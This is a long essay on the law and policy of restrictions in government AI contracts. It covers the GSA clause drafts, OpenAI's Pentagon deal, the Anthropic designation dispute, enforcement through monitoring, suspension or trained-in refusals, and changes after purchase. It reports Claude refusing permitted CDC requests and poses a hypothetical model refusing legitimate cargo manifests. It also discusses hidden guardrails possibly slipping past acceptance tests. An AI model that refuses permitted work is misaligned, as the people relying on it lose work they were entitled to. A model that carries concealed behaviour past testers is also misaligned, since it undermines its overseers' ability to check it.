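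The memorandum bound officials, who take orders from Hegseth. It did not change contracts that vendors had already signed, and a company that refused the new language could still decline to sell. The memorandum is also in some tension with the rest of the administration's purchasing policy. The administration has been overhauling the FAR to make agencies buy more commercial products with fewer special requirements, and companies ordinarily sell commercial AI with usage policies. A vendor could argue that a compulsory "any lawful use" clause departs from standard commercial practice.

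For civilian purchases, GSA at first went further. On 6 March it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have required contractors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused to produce outputs or carry out analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A contractor would have been responsible for the vendor's compliance even if it only resold the model. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned that the clause would also override the vendor's commercial terms, including those the government had already agreed to.

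GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Tolliver would probably have had to switch off a filter that blocked requests for personal files, but it could have left in place any tendency to refuse them that the model had learned in training. The draft also let an agency and a contractor agree to revise the licence for a particular order. Tolliver could still have obtained its ban on personal files, but only by persuading the officer to write it in. Under the older practice, the standard licence included the ban unless she objected.

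The draft was poorly received. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns", particularly about the licence for any lawful purpose. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* noted that government contracts traditionally respect commercial licences where possible, and that GSA proposed to reverse this.

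On 17 June GSA published a second draft for comment, which replaced the broad licence with one limited to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also dropped the ban on refusals, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Under such a licence, Tolliver may not need a separate ban on particular uses. If the agency writes an order that covers only checking cargo manifests, the licence does not allow it to compile files on dock workers.

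GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the ordinary regulations for a whole group of contracts before formal rulemaking. Since 19 October the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations in which a language model is a material feature and will handle government data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Officers may also add it to existing contracts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comments, on a date GSA has not yet announced.

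The clause still overrides the contractor's commercial agreements wherever the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reported that GSA had brought back the licence allowing use for any lawful purpose or the ban on refusals, but neither set out the final licence wording. If GSA left both out, a restriction on surveillance need not conflict with the clause. A cautious vendor would still put the restriction in the order, where the officer has to see it.

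### What OpenAI's agreement adds to existing law

Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed". OpenAI disclosed some of the wording but not the full text or the type of contract, so Tillipman's March 2026 analysis is based on extracts.

The disclosed terms allow any lawful use. They address autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and the military's role in policing by referring to existing laws and the department's own policies. On 2 March, after a boycott by users and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, Altman announced an amendment that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed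 that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

A promise to obey the law adds little, since the department has to obey it anyway. But OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If that wording has the effect OpenAI suggests, the contract would keep today's limits even if Congress or the department later relaxed them. This would matter most for autonomous weapons, where part of the limit is a policy the department can rewrite on its own.

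The surveillance term could add more, depending on how one reads it. Suppose the Pentagon lawfully buys phone-location data and has the model assemble files on individual Americans. The files are allowed if "consistent with applicable laws" means the department promises only what the law already requires, but they breach the agreement if the ban stands on its own. Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure favours the first reading and leaves the department to interpret the law. She also worries about the word "intentionally", because officials could describe information about Americans as a by-product of a broader task. Anthropic's bans, by contrast, applied whether or not the use was lawful.

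The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is the restriction that most clearly goes beyond existing law, because no statute forbids the National Security Agency to use a commercial language model. It is easier to apply than a ban on "surveillance" because it restricts who may use the system. Its form is its weak point, because the public has only OpenAI's account of what the Pentagon affirmed, and an affirmation outside the contract might not bind anyone.

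OpenAI relies most on its technical controls. It says that it will provide the models only through the cloud, run its own filters and monitoring, and keep staff with security clearances involved. These controls would let OpenAI monitor and block uses, even though it accepted softer contract wording than Anthropic had. Anthropic had delivered its models and could not see what the department did with them. It is unclear what would happen if OpenAI's filters blocked a use that the contract permits, but Hegseth's instruction to avoid models with such constraints suggests that the department would object. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped that good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them".

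### Whether official consent is enough

An accepted restriction is arguably legitimate because the public, through its representatives, has authorised the officer to decide what the agency buys and on what terms. She could have bought elsewhere, so the ban is the government's decision as well as Tolliver's. This argument applies only if the official had the authority to accept the ban and a fair chance to know about it. It doesn't apply if the ban appeared only in Tolliver's contract with a reseller.

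Even when an official knowingly accepts a use restriction and is authorised to do so, a critic can object that authority to buy software does not obviously include authority to decide how the government surveils its citizens. Tillipman argues that agreements between the government and individual vendors were never designed to provide public deliberation or democratic accountability, and that questions about surveillance and lethal force belong to Congress and the courts.

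Congress told officers to accept customary commercial terms, but that does not show that senators approved private bans on military operations. The Senate report on the 1994 statute, which TechNet quotes, gives reasons such as shorter lead times and less need for expensive product testing.

A better answer is that the officer has decided much less than the objection implies. She has agreed only that her agency won't use one product to compile files. The agency may still compile them by hand or with another company's model, and the ban doesn't bind other agencies. If the agency's managers may choose not to compile files at all, they may also agree not to use one product for it. Removing the ban wouldn't transfer the decision to the legislature either. Hegseth's memorandum was not an act of Congress, and under an "any lawful use" term the executive initially decides what the law allows. Tillipman's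 criticism applies to both kinds of contract, and it supports legislation much more strongly than it supports ignoring a ban that an agency has agreed to.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Voters can hold officials responsible for accepting a restriction only if they can find out about it, and much military contracting is secret. A secret licence that permits every lawful use has the same problem and may hide more, because the public can't tell which uses the officials had in mind. Publishing the use restrictions, with classified details left out, would largely solve this problem. Until then, Tolliver can give the agency a good answer by pointing to the officer's signature, but that answer is less satisfying to a citizen who asks who decided on the restriction.

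Some critics worry that a contract lets current officials bind their successors. American courts have long been wary of this. Mississippi sold a company the right to run a lottery for twenty-five years and then banned lotteries. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public morals. Tolliver's clause restricts the government much less. It does not prevent a new administration from compiling files without Tolliver's model, and under an ordinary federal contract the government may end the arrangement for its own convenience. Under an other transaction, it may do so only if the parties included that right in the agreement. In practice, the restriction lasts as long as the government wants to keep using the model. A government that can't do without the model is in a worse position, but that is because it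 depends on Tolliver, as it would even without the restriction.

Finally, the seller may have had more bargaining power. An officer with one bidder and a deadline may sign a clause that she thinks is foolish. Her consent still counts, since both she and Tolliver were free to refuse the deal, but it is poor evidence that the government thought the restriction wise. This may not happen often with AI, because the government is an enormous customer and by early 2026 had found several vendors willing to accept all lawful uses. The buyer can also apply pressure. If Anthropic had given in to Hegseth's threats in February, its consent to "all lawful uses" would have been less free than that of an officer who accepts a ban from the only bidder.

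## Enforcing agreed restrictions while the system is in use

Suppose the Port Inspection Agency signed a contract with Tolliver that bans compiling files about individuals, and a year later one of the agency's teams starts compiling them. To enforce the ban, Tolliver first has to find out about the files and conclude that they break the contract. Tolliver's options then depend on where the model runs and what kind of agreement the agency signed.

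### Finding out about a breach

If Tolliver hosts the model, every request passes through its servers, so it can keep logs and run software that looks for banned uses. But customers with sensitive data often insist that the vendor not read what they send, so Tolliver may have promised not to look. If Tolliver has delivered the model to run on someone else's servers, it can't see how the model is used and can only hope that the prime contractor, an uneasy official or a journalist will tell it about a banned use.

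Anthropic was in this weaker position because it had already delivered its models to the Pentagon. Michael, the under secretary, complained that an Anthropic executive had raised questions about a military use with a company that supplies the department with operational software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and that Amodei told the department he had no objection to it.

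Parloff (2026) reported in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of a hearing in July, that the government's lawyer told Judge Rita Lin that no company executive had any business questioning how and why the military used the company's technology. If that is right, a vendor that has delivered its model can only take the buyer's word that it is keeping to the contract.

### From a complaint to termination

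Once a vendor concludes that the buyer has broken a restriction, it has five main ways to respond.

| Action | Hosted model | Delivered model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Possible | Possible |
| Legal claim | Possible, and the vendor may have logs as evidence | Possible, but the vendor may have little evidence |
| Refusal trained into the model | Possible, since the vendor can install a new version itself | Possible only in a later version that the buyer agrees to install |
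| Suspension of access | Possible, often within minutes | Not possible |
| Termination | Ends the contract, and the vendor can end access too | Ends the contract, but the model still runs until the buyer removes it |

This table covers only what is technically possible. The contract may forbid some of these actions.

A complaint to the contracting officer who signed the ban may be enough, because she may not know what the team is doing and can tell it to stop.

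If she won't, Tolliver can bring a legal claim, but a court is unlikely to order the agency to stop, though it might order a private customer to. Even when the federal government infringes a software company's copyright, the company can recover only money. The Navy copied Bitmanagement's graphics program too widely, and the company sued in 2016. In 2022 it won $154,400, a small fraction of what it had asked for. Tolliver would also struggle to prove what the breach had cost it. Bitmanagement could base its claim on a price per copy, but Tolliver has never sold anyone the right to compile files on dock workers.

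Training a model to refuse takes longer than putting a filter in front of it, and it is hard to make the model refuse only the prohibited requests. Tolliver would have to teach the model to refuse to build a file on a dock worker but still list a ship's crew. A host could use a filter with the existing model in the meantime. If Tolliver has delivered the model, the agency can keep using the old version.

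Suspension is faster, and a host can limit it to one team or one feature. Companies use this power even when it costs them money. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But those firms did not have the protections that American procurement law gives a federal agency.

Termination would also end the cargo checks, a use nobody objects to. Tillipman adds that termination comes too late to prevent the use that prompted it.

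### The duty to keep working

Federal contractors have much less freedom to stop performing than parties to an ordinary commercial contract, who may usually stop if the other side commits a serious breach. Under FAR 52.212-4(d), a standard clause for commercial purchases, the contractor must "proceed diligently with performance" until the parties resolve any dispute arising under the contract. The general disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, imposes the same duty and requires the contractor to comply with the contracting officer's decision. Officials have been rewriting the FAR, but Tillipman still described this as the usual rule in March 2026.

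The rule protects the public from a shipyard that abandons a half-built destroyer over an unpaid invoice. It is less well suited to a use restriction, because the team may finish its files before anyone rules on Tolliver's claim.

GSA's standard clause on commercial licences covers this situation more directly and forbids the supplier to suspend or end the government's rights unilaterally, except as the contract allows. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence must bring a claim and keep performing. If the port agency bought Tolliver's model on these terms, Tolliver could not rely on the ban alone to cut off the team. It would also need a right to suspend access, which a careful vendor would negotiate before the sale.

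Tolliver could argue that it isn't suspending anything, because it promised a model for checking cargo and the agency still has everything it bought after the files are blocked. The agency could reply that the duty to continue exists to stop contractors from deciding such questions for themselves. Tolliver's argument is stronger if the contract limits the work to manifests, and much weaker if blocking the files also slows down the cranes.

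There is also a narrow exception for serious breaches by the government. The standard clauses cover disputes "arising under" the contract, a phrase that federal rules have traditionally reserved for disputes that some other contract clause can resolve, such as a claim for more pay after the agency changes an order. The clauses may therefore not cover a plain breach by the government. In *Malone v. United States* (1988), for instance, the Federal Circuit excused a painting contractor who had refused to continue a job, because the contracting officer had misled him about the standard of work required. But if a contractor relies on this exception and a judge later decides that the breach was too minor, the contractor is in default and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Agencies can also use a stricter version of the disputes clause that removes this exception, and they are most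 likely to do so where national security depends on the work.

The government has far more ways to end a contract than the contractor does. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, lists the government's ordinary powers to end a contract for its own convenience or for the contractor's breach, order changes within the contract's general scope, and agree with a prime contractor to remove a supplier. The standard clauses give the contractor no matching right to end a contract for convenience.

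If Tolliver supplies the model through a prime contractor, the FAR duty binds the prime contractor directly, and Tolliver's duties depend on the private agreement between them. That agreement might let Tolliver suspend access immediately. The prime contractor would then still owe the agency a working system but have no model to run it, so a careful one will insist that Tolliver also keep working during disputes.

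### Enforcement under an "other transaction"

Under an "other transaction", these duties apply only if the parties write them into the agreement. Tolliver could negotiate a right to suspend a banned use, on terms that require written notice to a named official, give her two days to reply, and limit the suspension to the team responsible. If the agreement doesn't cover suspension, Tolliver would probably have to rely on general contract law and show that the breach was serious enough to allow it to stop.

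A vendor might be unable to use even a clear right to suspend or terminate during a war. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders depended heavily on Claude. According to the report, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual, and it could not enforce them by suspending Claude because it could not reach a deployed model. In his memorandum of March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, but the California court found nothing in the government's record to suggest that it could. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already denied in April that it had any "kill switch".

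A deployed model is also static, so it doesn't drift or degrade. Before accepting a newly trained replacement, the department and outside cloud providers tested it with prompts that resembled real tasks, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, so any refusal it trained into Claude had to pass the customer's tests before the model was accepted.

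The government dropped its claim about shutting off Claude mid-operation and focused instead on the risk from new versions. At the July hearing, its lawyer compared Claude with a rifle, which an inspector can take apart. He argued that a model is too large and opaque for that, so the department has to wonder whether each update contains a secretly added guardrail. Judge Lin asked whether shipments of drones posed the same problem. In her ruling, she found no evidence that the existing tests would miss such a change. The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government's concern, holding that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

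The government is right that testing has limits, because even a large set of prompts could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Disclosure would help a lot. If Tolliver tells the agency that its next version will refuse to build personal files, the agency can check what else it refuses and decline to install it. Hiding the refusal would take that choice away, even if the contract bans the files.

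### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

The government's best-documented example of a guardrail blocking legitimate public work is from the CDC, where Claude refused requests in 2025 even though the agency was trying to use it for a permitted purpose. The government's lawyer raised these refusals at the July hearing and said the department feared the same thing could happen when the safety of soldiers and civilians might be at stake. Lin replied that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions.

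Anthropic makes its government models, called Claude Gov, partly to avoid such problems. According to its brief, the commercial versions may refuse to work with classified material, which Claude Gov is trained to handle better. For the CDC, Anthropic developed a fix with its partners and the government, and during the later contract talks it told the Pentagon that the issue was "now almost resolved". The California court does not describe the technical details.

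These refusals were not enforcement, because nobody had concluded that the CDC was breaking its contract, but the agency still needed the vendor's help to get its work done. A delay of days may be tolerable for a scientist summarising research but disastrous in an outbreak. Before buying a model, an agency that expects to ask it about dangerous subjects should test it on them and agree with the vendor how quickly the vendor will fix mistaken refusals.

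### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli Ministry of Defense is a clearer case of enforcement, and it shows that a company can disable services it hosts. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store a vast collection of recorded phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the ministry, which the *Guardian* identified as Unit 8200.

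Smith cited Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He said the reporters had information that the company could not get because of its customer privacy commitments. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the ministry's files. They found support for parts of the report, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

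Microsoft then disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but left its cybersecurity work for Israel in place. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, the suspension denied the unit Microsoft's services but did not end the surveillance.

The seven weeks between the article and the suspension are hard to judge. The delay gave the unit time to leave, but a vendor that cuts off a military customer the day a newspaper report appears may be acting on a mistake. Microsoft also had some reason for caution, because it had said in May that earlier reviews found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The investigation produced some evidence, and the company suspended only the services in question.

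Whether this was enforcement depends on the ministry's contract, which is not public. If the ministry had accepted the standard terms, as Smith's account implies, Microsoft was acting on a promise its customer had made. But Microsoft alone decided that the promise had been broken, and no tribunal reviewed that decision before the suspension. American procurement rules did not govern the deal. If a US agency had bought the same services under GSA's standard clause, Microsoft would have needed a contractual right to suspend them.

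### Applying a rule and approving each use

Whether enforcement gives the vendor a role in the agency's decisions, as critics often suggest, depends on how the restriction works. An inspector who wants to know whether she may build a file on a crane driver can read the ban and find out. Tolliver doesn't know she is checking, and it can't favour one investigation over another. If she has to ask Tolliver for permission each time, the company becomes a participant in the agency's decisions, and it can approve one investigation and refuse the next, perhaps because it dislikes the second target.

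Michael accused Anthropic of wanting the second arrangement. He wrote in his memorandum that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he said this referred to a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans.

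Anthropic denies that it asked for an approval role. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any limit on the chain of decisions beyond the usage restrictions. In February 2026 Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

Even if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon would have needed to make the call he describes only for a use that the contract banned. It would have lost nothing by being able to ask for an exception, since the use would otherwise have stayed banned. But Anthropic would still have decided each request, possibly while an officer waited on the phone. Michael had good reason to dislike that, although this power is much narrower than a general right to approve operations.

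A contract can allow exceptions without requiring the agency to call Tolliver first. Tolliver and the agency could agree beforehand that the ban does not apply when officials have a warrant or are looking for explosives. They could also let a senior official declare an emergency, use the model and report to Tolliver the next day. Tolliver could complain afterwards if the official abused the exception, but it would not decide whether the search went ahead.

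The executive's question about a military operation came closer to overstepping. A vendor may need to ask whether a use falls within the contract, but it should ask the official responsible for the contract and keep that question separate from whether the operation is a good idea. Otherwise the customer may reasonably suspect that the company is judging the operation.

### Who decides what a vague rule means

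A critic can object that this distinction is oversimplified. Tolliver's ban clearly covers a record of one dock worker's movements over six months, but it is less clear whether it covers a spreadsheet of everyone on shift when a container disappeared. If Tolliver decides that the spreadsheet is a "file", it uses much the same discretion as a company that approves uses one by one. "Mass surveillance" is even vaguer, since nobody has said how many people must be watched for the term to apply.

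The objection is partly right. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but someone has to decide whether it applies to a bicycle or a toy car. This discretion covers only doubtful cases, whereas a right to approve each use also covers clear ones. Tolliver cannot honestly interpret a ban on personal files as a ban on checking cargo manifests. A more precise contract leaves fewer doubtful cases. For example, a ban on "location records covering more than one day, without a warrant" would answer most of the inspectors' questions.

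Replacing the ban with "any lawful use" would only move the discretion to the government. The parties can give the final decision to a neutral tribunal so that neither side controls it.

American contract law already provides a process for settling disputes over what a term means. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a contractor can ask for an interpretation of a term as well as for money. The contracting officer decides first, and the contractor can then appeal to a contract appeals board or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that a contractor does not have to stop work before the court can rule on whether it must perform. Tolliver could therefore keep the model running and ask whether the spreadsheet breaks the ban. It would have to accept the answer if it lost, so the process does not give it a veto.

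Tillipman expects the tribunal to rule months or years after the contested use, so it matters most whose interpretation applies until then. The government's applies under the usual federal rules, but the vendor's applies when a host has a contractual right to suspend access. Parties to an other transaction could agree to follow the government's interpretation for some uses and the vendor's for others. The inspectors could put the spreadsheet aside for a week while an arbitrator considers it, but a crew facing an incoming missile cannot wait, so in that case the government should act first and be held accountable afterwards. An arbitrator with a security clearance could settle many disputes within days.

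Secrecy can prevent even a patient court from deciding a contract dispute. In 1991 the Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft and blamed its contractors for the delays. The contractors replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology, but the courts could not examine that defence without exposing military secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began. A dispute over whether Claude had helped to select a target could end the same way, with no ruling on whether anyone broke the contract.

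## Changing the restrictions after the purchase

The contract allows the Port Inspection Agency to use Tolliver's model to help choose which ships to board. If Tolliver decides that the model should no longer be used this way, it has to create a new restriction, either by announcing a new rule or by changing the product without changing the rules.

### How a vendor can change what a buyer may do

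The most obvious way for a vendor to change the restrictions is to rewrite its usage policy. Many contracts refer to the policy on the vendor's website instead of reproducing it, and the vendor can edit that page without amending the contract. Later edits have no effect if the contract incorporates the policy "dated 3 March", but if it incorporates the policy "as amended from time to time", the vendor can argue that the buyer agreed in advance to every future version.

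American courts have been wary of that argument when the customer didn't know about the change. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted new terms on its website, including a waiver of class actions, and a customer kept using the service for four years without seeing them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the new terms did not bind him, because nobody has to keep checking a website for contract changes.

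A vendor that hosts its model can also switch off the service for certain places, users or functions. For example, Tolliver could disable the boarding team's accounts. It could also renew an expiring contract only if the agency accepts a ban on using the model for boardings, which is fair if the agency gets enough notice.

Finally, the vendor can retire the model or replace it with one that refuses more. Vendors often retire old models because keeping them running costs money. Suppose the port agency's contract promises "access to Tolliver's language model for reviewing documents". Tolliver replaces last year's model with one it has trained to be more careful about weapons and dangerous chemicals. The agency checks 3,000 manifests a day, and the new model refuses one in fifty, mostly those that mention firearm parts or explosives, which the inspectors most want to check. Somebody now has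 to read 60 manifests a day by hand. This takes twenty hours at twenty minutes each, and the agency no longer has the clerks to do it.

Yet the text of the contract is the same. Tolliver still supplies a language model, and its usage policy still permits every use it permitted last year. The bargain has changed because the contract describes the product in general terms, while the agency relies on how one particular model behaves. Retiring a model can have a similar effect even if the replacement refuses no requests. If the new model is worse at picking out suspicious ships, the agency loses a capability it thought it had bought.

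Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this problem "version drift" and note that even a beneficial update can change which requests a model will process. Their paper reports no experiments and promotes a proprietary design without disclosing its details, but the risk exists regardless of the design's merits. They recommend that the buyer control when it upgrades, with a right to stay on a particular version (pinning) or return to an earlier one (rollback).

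Pinning means the agency keeps any flaws in the old model and Tolliver has to keep running it. The agency could instead write a test into the contract. The two sides could choose 500 sample manifests and agree that any replacement must process at least as many of them as the old model did. Tolliver would then break the contract if it supplied a model that refused too many.

A buyer with a delivered model can keep the old version, but the vendor can stop supporting it. The buyer may then have to choose between an ageing model and a newer, more restrictive one.

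### The rules on amending a contract

Under the basic rule for the US government's commercial purchases, changes to the terms "may be made only by written agreement of the parties". An email from Tolliver announcing a ban on boardings therefore doesn't amend the contract, even if the agency never replies.

The rule's wording has stayed the same for decades, but its paragraph letter has changed. It was paragraph (c) of FAR 52.212-4 in the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, and people still often cite it that way. It is paragraph (d) in the FAR Council's *Part 12* (2025), a model text for agencies to use while the council rewrites the FAR. The duty to keep working during a dispute moved from (d) to (e) at the same time. Defence contracting officers have had to use the revised Part 12 since 1 February 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation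 (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* (2026).

The clause numbers may change again. The council formally proposed its new Part 12 on 18 September 2026 and gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reported in June that the council is also considering moving every clause to a new subpart, where the numbers would begin with 52.4.

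The rule may have a gap, because when parts of a commercial contract conflict, the FAR Council's text ranks an addendum, such as an attached licence, above the paragraph on changes. If Tolliver's licence lets it revise the usage policy whenever it likes, Tolliver could argue that the licence prevails. The agency could answer that it cannot have agreed in writing to a restriction that did not exist when it signed. The agency would be wiser to cross out the revision clause before signing.

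GSA has largely closed this gap for purchases under its own contracts. Paragraph (w)(1)(vi) of GSAR 552.212-4, in GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023), lets a contractor revise its licence terms without the government's agreement only if the changes are not material. A change is material, and requires a "bilateral modification" accepted by both sides, if it alters the government's rights or obligations, raises its prices, lowers the overall level of service or limits another right in the contract. This paragraph takes precedence over the licence, so a revision clause in the licence doesn't help the vendor. When GSA amended the paragraph in 2018, it explained that the terms in force at the award take precedence over terms the vendor updates by itself.

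A ban on using the model for boardings is plainly a material change, but a new address for complaints is not. A vendor may also present a restriction as a clarification. If Tolliver adds that its ban on personal files "includes shift lists", it may believe it has only explained the old rule. But if the old rule was unclear on this point, the new sentence settles it against the agency, and so probably changes the government's rights.

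The contracting officer also has duties under *Changes in commercial supplier agreements*, a section of GSA's acquisition manual. She must consider how updated terms affect the government's rights, negotiate if necessary, and keep a current copy of the agreement in the contract file. If she keeps the earlier copies as well, the agency can later prove what the usage policy was on the day she signed.

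These rules cover changes to the terms, so they help little when only the model changes. The agency must then rely on what the contract says about the product. Under the FAR Council's text, the government can require a contractor to redo services that don't meet the contract's requirements, and the contractor warrants that what it delivers is fit for the purpose the contract describes. If that purpose is "reviewing cargo manifests, including those for dangerous goods", a model that refuses to review manifests for dangerous goods is not fit for it. If the contract promises only "AI services", the agency has a weak case. Even if the agency wins, the contractor is normally not liable for the knock-on costs of a defect in something the government has accepted, such as the cost of cranes standing idle for a day.

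### The government's power to order changes

In many non-commercial contracts, the government can order changes without the contractor's agreement. The standard clause for many construction contracts lets the contracting officer change the specifications, the design or the method of work within the contract's general scope, according to SamSearch's *FAR 52.243-4—Changes* (2026), a commercial guide to the rules. If the Navy wants a pier four metres longer, the builder has to comply and can claim more money and time. But ordering a dry dock instead of the pier would be a "cardinal change", which courts treat as a breach of the contract.

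Tolliver has no such power over the agency. This imbalance is easier to defend than it looks, because contractors know about the clause when they bid and the government pays for what it orders.

The standard terms for commercial products leave out this power, so an agency that buys an off-the-shelf model on those terms can't order the vendor to retrain it or lift a ban. Even in a non-commercial contract, the power is poorly suited to changing use restrictions. An officer who has hired a company to build a custom model could probably order the company to make the model read Korean as well as English. She would have more trouble deleting a ban on surveillance, because the ban is a condition of the licence and not part of the design.

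### Agreements under pressure

A vendor that needs a signature may try to force one. In the spring of 1900, a group of fishermen signed on in San Francisco to work for a salmon-canning company in Alaska. The company promised most of them 50 dollars for the season, plus two cents for each red salmon they caught. When they reached Pyramid Harbor, they stopped work and demanded 100 dollars. The company's superintendent could not find other fishermen in such a remote place during a short season, so he signed a new agreement.

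When the men returned to San Francisco, the company refused to pay more than the original wages, and they sued. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company because the men had promised only the work they already owed in return for the extra money. Under the pre-existing duty rule, a promise to do what one is already bound to do does not make the other side's new promise binding.

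The fishermen claimed the company had given them bad nets, but the trial judge didn't believe them. If he had, they would have looked much less like extortionists, because the company would have failed to keep its side of the agreement.

Suppose Tolliver tells the port agency that it will keep the model running only if the agency accepts a ban on boardings. Fourteen ships are waiting, so the contracting officer signs. Tolliver has given the agency nothing beyond the service it already owed, so under the rule the new ban would not bind the agency. If Tolliver had blocked the boardings without asking for a signature, it would have breached the original agreement without creating a new one.

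Critics of the pre-existing duty rule point out that it can be too easy to avoid and can block fair changes. Tolliver might add a free afternoon of training and claim that the agency got something in return for signing. A contractor whose job turns out to be much bigger than anyone expected may also deserve more money. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), a refuse collector in Newport, Rhode Island, asked the city for an extra 10,000 dollars a year because 400 new homes had unexpectedly been added to his rounds. The city council agreed, and the state's supreme court upheld the increase. It held that parties may change a contract they have not finished performing if they do so voluntarily and the change is fair given events they had not anticipated.

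Courts can deal with the pressure itself through the doctrine of economic duress, which lets a party cancel an agreement if the other side obtained it by an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), Loral had a contract to make radar sets for the US Navy and bought gear parts from Austin. Austin stopped deliveries and demanded higher prices and a second order. Loral asked ten other approved manufacturers, but none could deliver in time, so it agreed to Austin's demands. New York's highest court let Loral recover the price increases. The court found that refusing the demands and suing Austin for breach would have been an inadequate remedy because Loral would still have been late with the radar sets.

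The port agency is in much the same position as Loral if no other model can take over before the ships are due to leave. A government may still find duress harder to prove than a company does. During the First World War, Bethlehem Steel bargained for very high profits on ships, and the government later claimed it had agreed to them under duress. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1942), partly because the government could have taken over the shipyards. An AI vendor could similarly argue that the government could have used the Defense Production Act. But Bethlehem was negotiating its original contracts, and had not threatened to break a promise it had already made.

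### When a change is justified

A vendor can sometimes justify a new restriction by pointing to something neither side knew when they signed, most plausibly a safety defect or a change in the law.

Suppose Tolliver discovers that its model confuses ships with similar names and has been sending armed officers to the wrong vessels. Tolliver should tell the agency that day which function is affected, how often the error occurs, how inspectors can work around it and when to expect a fix. If somebody could get hurt before an official has time to respond, Tolliver can also reasonably block the function until the official responds. After that, the agency should decide whether to keep using the model with a person checking every name because, although Tolliver knows more about the fault, the agency knows more about the danger of letting a ship go.

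The defect is Tolliver's real reason only if Tolliver would restore the function after fixing the fault. If it would keep the block anyway, it is objecting to boardings and using the defect as an excuse.

The standard terms contain no general exception for safety. They excuse a contractor that cannot perform because of events beyond its control and without its fault or negligence, but a defect in Tolliver's own model may not qualify. Tolliver should therefore ask the contracting officer to agree to the restriction in writing. Better still, the two sides could write an emergency procedure into the original contract.

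A change in the law fits the standard terms better, because the events that can excuse a contractor include acts of the government as lawmaker. The contractor must tell the contracting officer in writing as soon as possible, deal with the problem quickly and report when it is over. Laws often take effect months after they pass, so a vendor that waits until the last day to mention one has not given proper notice. The new restriction should go no further than the law requires. If a statute taking effect on 1 January bans the use of phone-location data without a warrant, Tolliver can block that use from that date, but it can't also end the boardings.

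The case is different if Tolliver's engineers change their minds. They may come to believe, perhaps rightly, that no language model should help direct armed officers. Tolliver can tell the agency so, offer a refund in return for a new ban on that use, and refuse to renew on the old terms. If the agency freely accepts the offer, the ban becomes a negotiated term. Until then, Tolliver should ordinarily keep its promise.

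### Starlink in Ukraine

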